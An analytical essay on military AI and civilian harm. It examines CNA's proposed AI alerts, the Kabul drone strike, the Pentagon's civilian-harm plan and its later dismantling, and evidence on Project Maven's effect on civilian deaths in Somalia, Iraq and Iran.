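A detailed record of civilian life could also help a military find people to attack. If the record shows which families sleep in a building and who visits them, an analyst can use it to locate a wanted man at home with his children. Lewis and Ilachinski leave this danger largely unexamined, although their survey of AI includes an example of the overlap, a research project in which AI would scan city cameras and review patterns of life to warn a soldier about threats. A government that wanted only the protective use would have to restrict who could search the data and for what purpose.

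AI might also help after a strike. Drones could photograph the damage, and software could sort through local reports of deaths. Lewis and Ilachinski mention Ushahidi, a platform that mapped violence in Kenya after the disputed 2007 election using witnesses' emails and text messages. Such reports can be false, and drone photographs can't show bodies under rubble. But without a way to find out who died, a military would never learn about the strikes in which its detector missed civilians.

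### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone attacked a car that American forces believed belonged to an Islamic State suicide bomber. The driver was an aid worker. The strike killed 10 civilians, including children.

Lewis and Ilachinski use this case to test their proposals. They identify two causes: the crew mistook the driver for a bomber, and other civilians moved into the target area. An alert about transient civilians, perhaps with an automatic pause, might have given commanders more time. Recognising a civilian pattern of life might have raised doubts about the target itself, since the car had reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's office that day.

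They wrote that the military was still investigating, but the US Air Force Inspector General had announced his findings in November 2021, three months before the paper came out. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. He also found that video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, although this was easy to miss at the time.

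The child is the best evidence for the alert, because two minutes might have been enough time to call off the strike. But Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes that the Inspector General also concluded that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake. The detector would have had to work with the same poor video. The crew also believed it was preventing an imminent attack on the airport, so even a correct alert would have come when waiting seemed dangerous.

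Even if the alert had worked and the crew had waited until the child left, the crew might still have fired at the driver, who was innocent. Only evidence about who he was could have saved him, so the civilian pattern of life is the more important proposal in this case, although it is not one of the four that Lewis and Ilachinski recommend starting with. It would have depended only on knowing that one of the car's stops was an aid office, not on seeing faces in a blurred video. Confirmation bias could still have defeated it, since a crew convinced that it was following a bomber might have decided that he was using the office as cover.

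Lewis and Ilachinski call the exercise a validating step, but they already knew the driver was innocent when they chose the tools that might have saved him. A fairer test would mix the Kabul footage with footage of real attackers, run the software on all of it, and give the footage to crews who did not know which was which.

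## What the Pentagon did afterwards and what AI targeting has shown

On 27 January 2022, a week before the date on CNA's paper, the US defence secretary ordered his department to write a plan for reducing civilian harm. CNA had already released its short summary, so officials could have known the main ideas, but they can't have been responding to the published paper. The Pentagon issued the plan, the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, on 25 August 2022. It has 11 objectives and 133 actions, which officials were supposed to finish by the end of September 2025.

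### Influence or resemblance

In the introduction to the Action Plan, officials wrote that they had built on earlier studies, but they didn't name them there. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that nine studies had been fundamental to the plan. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, lists the studies' publishers, and CNA is not among them. They are RAND, Army Forces Command, the inspector general's own office, the Air Force's inspector general, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Joint Staff.

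Lewis may still have influenced the plan through other organizations' publications. He co-wrote RAND's 2022 assessment for Congress, which is probably one of the nine publications. The earliest dates from April 2013, the same year as his study for the Pentagon's lessons-learned office. But any such influence would have come from his research on casualties, and would not show whether the AI proposals had any effect.

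On its page *Civilian Harm Mitigation*, CNA claims that its recommendations from two decades of work informed the Action Plan, but it doesn't single out the 2022 paper. CNA also lists the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office as a client and says it is currently evaluating new technologies for civilian protection. CNA clearly had access to the right people, but that isn't evidence that they adopted the paper's four alerts.

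In Action 4.n, the Pentagon told its research chief to report on weapons, sensors and command systems that could help reduce civilian harm, including "emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence/machine learning and augmented reality". The research chief was to consult the AI office but got no new money for the task. The DoD Inspector General counts reports from the research chief as progress on this objective but doesn't describe what they recommended. So there is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted to look into AI for civilian protection, but much less evidence that it meant to build any particular tool.

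The plan has more in common with CNA's analysis of causes. Objective 5 deals with misidentification, which officials thought could be a frequent cause of harm. They blamed cognitive biases, and their remedies relied on people: training, clearer rules for identifying a target, and "red teams" to challenge what others believe about the target.

Objective 4 responds to the complaint that targeting staff had studied effects on the enemy much more than effects on civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski had made a similar complaint about surveillance. Officials were to study civilian patterns of life, enter the locations of aid groups in intelligence databases and connect those databases to command systems. That connection might have helped in Kunduz, where the crew had no access to the no-strike list.

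The Pentagon also told its weapons buyers to consider a planned way to abort an attack after launch, which resembles the Shift Cold tactic. It updated the relevant safety standard in September 2023. None of these measures is an order for any of the four alerts. People who had studied the same wars could also have thought of them without reading CNA's work.

The department turned the plan into standing policy in December 2023 with DoDI 3000.17, an instruction on civilian harm. The DoD Inspector General says the instruction is meant to carry out the Action Plan and the 2016 executive order. CNA names Lewis, then an adviser at the State Department, as a primary author of that order, so we can trace his indirect influence on the instruction. But that influence comes from his work on casualties and is not evidence that officials took up the AI proposals.

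### From 40 staff to nine

The plan's main institution was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that would analyse civilian harm across the armed forces, and advise and train commanders. Congress required it by law. Officials planned to start with about 30 staff and expected to need 50 to 70 eventually.

In *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) cites an unreleased Pentagon report that put the Center's staff at 40 in January 2025 and nine at the end of that year. Two defence officials told him the number was still nine in July 2026. Before the cuts, the Center had given basic training to 212 people from military commands and other agencies.

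The cuts followed proposals in February 2025 from the acting policy chief and the Army secretary, who each gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth options to close the Center or shrink it drastically. The Army also recommended dropping the Action Plan and the instruction. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center. By April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision and the law was still in force, but much of the department had stopped its work on civilian harm. The steering committee no longer met, the Army had stopped paying for the new database, and one command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and functions as early as March 2025.

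The DoD Inspector General published these findings on 13 May 2026 and concluded that the department had not fully carried out any of the 11 objectives. In February 2025, seven were mostly complete and four partly complete, according to the main text of the Inspector General's report (an appendix gives six and five). After the work stopped, the evaluators rated all 11 at risk.

The programme had problems before the cuts. At least 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee didn't settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. The Joint Staff also never set common levels of confidence for deciding that a target has been positively identified, and said the plan hadn't required it to. Without a common standard, it is hard to test whether software improves identification, because two commands may require different levels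 of confidence.

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, answered that the department was complying with the law, since it had appointed a responsible official and the Center still had full-time staff. The DoD Inspector General disagreed because the law also assigns the Center specific tasks, and Colby had not explained how the Center could do them.

Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced harm over the following year. That is plausible, but nobody can check it properly because there was never an agreed way to tell whether the plan worked. The Government Accountability Office had recommended that the department set goals and measures for the plan's effects, and the department had refused.

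Some officials wanted to save the Pentagon's civilian-protection program. In August, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration. In September, however, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

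### A database lost and an assistant gained

The database that the Army stopped funding would have held records of civilian harm from every command and was due to enter use in October 2025. Testers had found it unusable, with serious problems in its data management and interfaces. Still, the Pentagon now has no common place to compare many incidents, which is how CNA found its patterns.

Meanwhile, the Center was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm. This is the closest the Pentagon is known to have come to Lewis and Ilachinski's programme inside its civilian-protection office. The assistant is for use after a strike and isn't one of the four warnings they put first, but they had also suggested using software to sort through reports of deaths.

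An AI assistant could help a staff of nine review more reports of civilian harm, but it can't supply evidence that nobody collected, and the staff would still have to check its conclusions. If it wrongly dismissed a true report, the family would get no acknowledgement and analysts would lose a case to learn from. A fair test would compare its assessments with those of experienced investigators on the same incidents, including some that the military had at first denied.

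The department still reports some civilian deaths. In its annual report for 2025, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen had killed 80 civilians at a port and 68 at a detention centre. Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian casualties, had referred both cases to the military (*The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). Most of those killed at the port worked there. The death toll doesn't show whether planners mistook the workers for combatants, overlooked them or accepted their deaths in advance.

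### The same software, used to find targets

While the civilian-protection programme shrank, Project Maven grew. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the project's two main parts. Computer-vision models trained on huge amounts of drone footage identify people, vehicles and other objects. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines the results with other intelligence on a single screen. Google was the military's first technology partner on the project but left in 2018 after protests.

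Lewis and Ilachinski wanted to use this kind of software to find what a crew must not hit. The same technology may also work for finding targets, but the two uses need different settings. If the software gives a 30 percent chance that a shape beside a wall is a person, a crew checking for bystanders should look again, because a second look is usually easy and a missed person may die. A crew searching for fighters should not attack on those odds. Even at 99 percent, it would know only that somebody is there, not whether that person is a fighter.

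An attack in Syria in 2019 shows how much depends on how AI is used. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

One of the men inside, Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people then attacked the wrong one. The same detection could have served as a warning that civilians might be driving past, which is almost exactly the alert for transient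 civilians that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed. But with troops nearby, the commander may have thought waiting was dangerous.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's analysis for Airwars, published in November 2026, is the only attempt so far to measure what happened to civilians when Maven arrived. The military introduced Maven's models at a base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Airwars compared the strikes it attributes to US forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The last row of the table adds a simple division.

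| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher number of deaths per strike.

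The share of strikes that harmed civilians is the closest measure here to CNA's harm rate. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in four if the underlying risk had not changed. The higher rate is worrying, but it's weak evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. The looser rules alone could explain both the extra strikes and a higher rate of harm.

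Data collection may matter too. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The later period includes 2019, and if researchers searched more thoroughly that year, they would have found more deaths even if the strikes had not changed.

Official figures are an unreliable measure of civilian harm. In February 2020, The Intercept reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Airwars thought the true death toll might be as much as 6,800 percent higher.

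The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars couldn't compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that didn't. Without that comparison, its figures can't show that Maven caused any of the deaths. They also can't rule out that Maven prevented some, since looser rules could have hidden a modest benefit. The data support Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence AI reduced harm, not the causal claim a reader could easily take from The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

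The early software might not have been able to help much. Bot Mutiny cites figures from Manson's book that put the first models' detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, where the military had recorded the first training footage, and they are weak evidence of how well the models of 2026 perform.

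Repeating the study on current operations would be harder because Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) counted 106 strikes that the command had acknowledged in 2026 by 3 December.

### Iraq and Minab

The first strikes the US military publicly linked to Maven took place in Iraq in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said computer vision had helped identify where there might be threats. Airwars reports that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom the group identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) calls him the first civilian killed in strikes the military had acknowledged carrying out with AI. Central Command later said it "did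 not know" about the use of AI there. If so, the military can't tell from this case whether its software contributed to his death.

The worst incident for which people have blamed Maven was a missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. Allam reports that Iranian health officials put the death toll above 165, most of them children under 12. Turse gives a toll of more than 150 and describes the strike as an American attack.

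*AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, goes further and attributes the mistake partly to Maven's recommendations. An AI system wrote that summary, and a notice on the page warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The claim is an allegation rather than a finding. US forces used AI in the Iran campaign, and a strike hit a school, but that doesn't show that software put the school on the target list. People relying on old intelligence could have made the mistake with or without Maven.

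The Center's remaining staff are best placed to investigate major incidents such as Minab, but officials told Turse that the staff were barred from doing so.

A school should be easier to recognise than most civilian sites, because hundreds of children arrive and leave at regular times. A civilian pattern of life might have revealed the school, if anyone had built one and checked it before the strike. An alert for a red cross or red crescent probably wouldn't have helped, since schools don't normally display either.

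### The case for AI targeting

Supporters of Maven argue that better technology protects civilians as well as soldiers. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven was critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen, and that it left the US military better prepared to win responsibly and precisely. Palantir sells the system, so this is not independent evidence. But Manson said in an interview reposted by techyes that many of the military operators she studied wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm. She also found that the military had intended the software for choosing targets, although Google said at the time that its work was for non-offensive uses.

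CNA's cases give the argument some support. With a shared screen, the Kunduz crew might have seen the no-strike list, and the Uruzgan commander might have seen that the analyst had spotted a child. Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue and possible targets in yellow. Maven is therefore already used to protect civilians, though it can only mark places that somebody has entered correctly.

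The speed of targeting decisions is harder to judge. Baptist News Global's *AI goes to war and schoolchildren are dead*, a critical commentary, reports that Maven let a crew of 20 match the targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war, and that military leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. If a crew of 20 split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The commentary also reports that almost 900 targets were struck in the first 12 hours of the war in Iran, or about 75 an hour. Planners may have prepared many of those targets long before the war, so we can't infer from the strike rate that anyone approved them in under a minute.

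Faster analysis could allow for tactical patience if crews used the time saved to check for civilians, but they could also use it to carry out more strikes. Suppose AI cuts the harm rate from 10 percent of strikes to 5 percent, but the force carries out 300 strikes instead of 100. The number of strikes that harm civilians would rise from 10 to 15. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whether the extra strikes were necessary, which the harm rate doesn't measure.

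The military has committed to AI targeting. In 2026 the deputy defence secretary wrote that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, a status that gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans and budgets. The UN talks on autonomous weapons are unlikely to restrict Maven, because the definition used there covers only systems that both select and strike a target, and with Maven a person still orders the strike.
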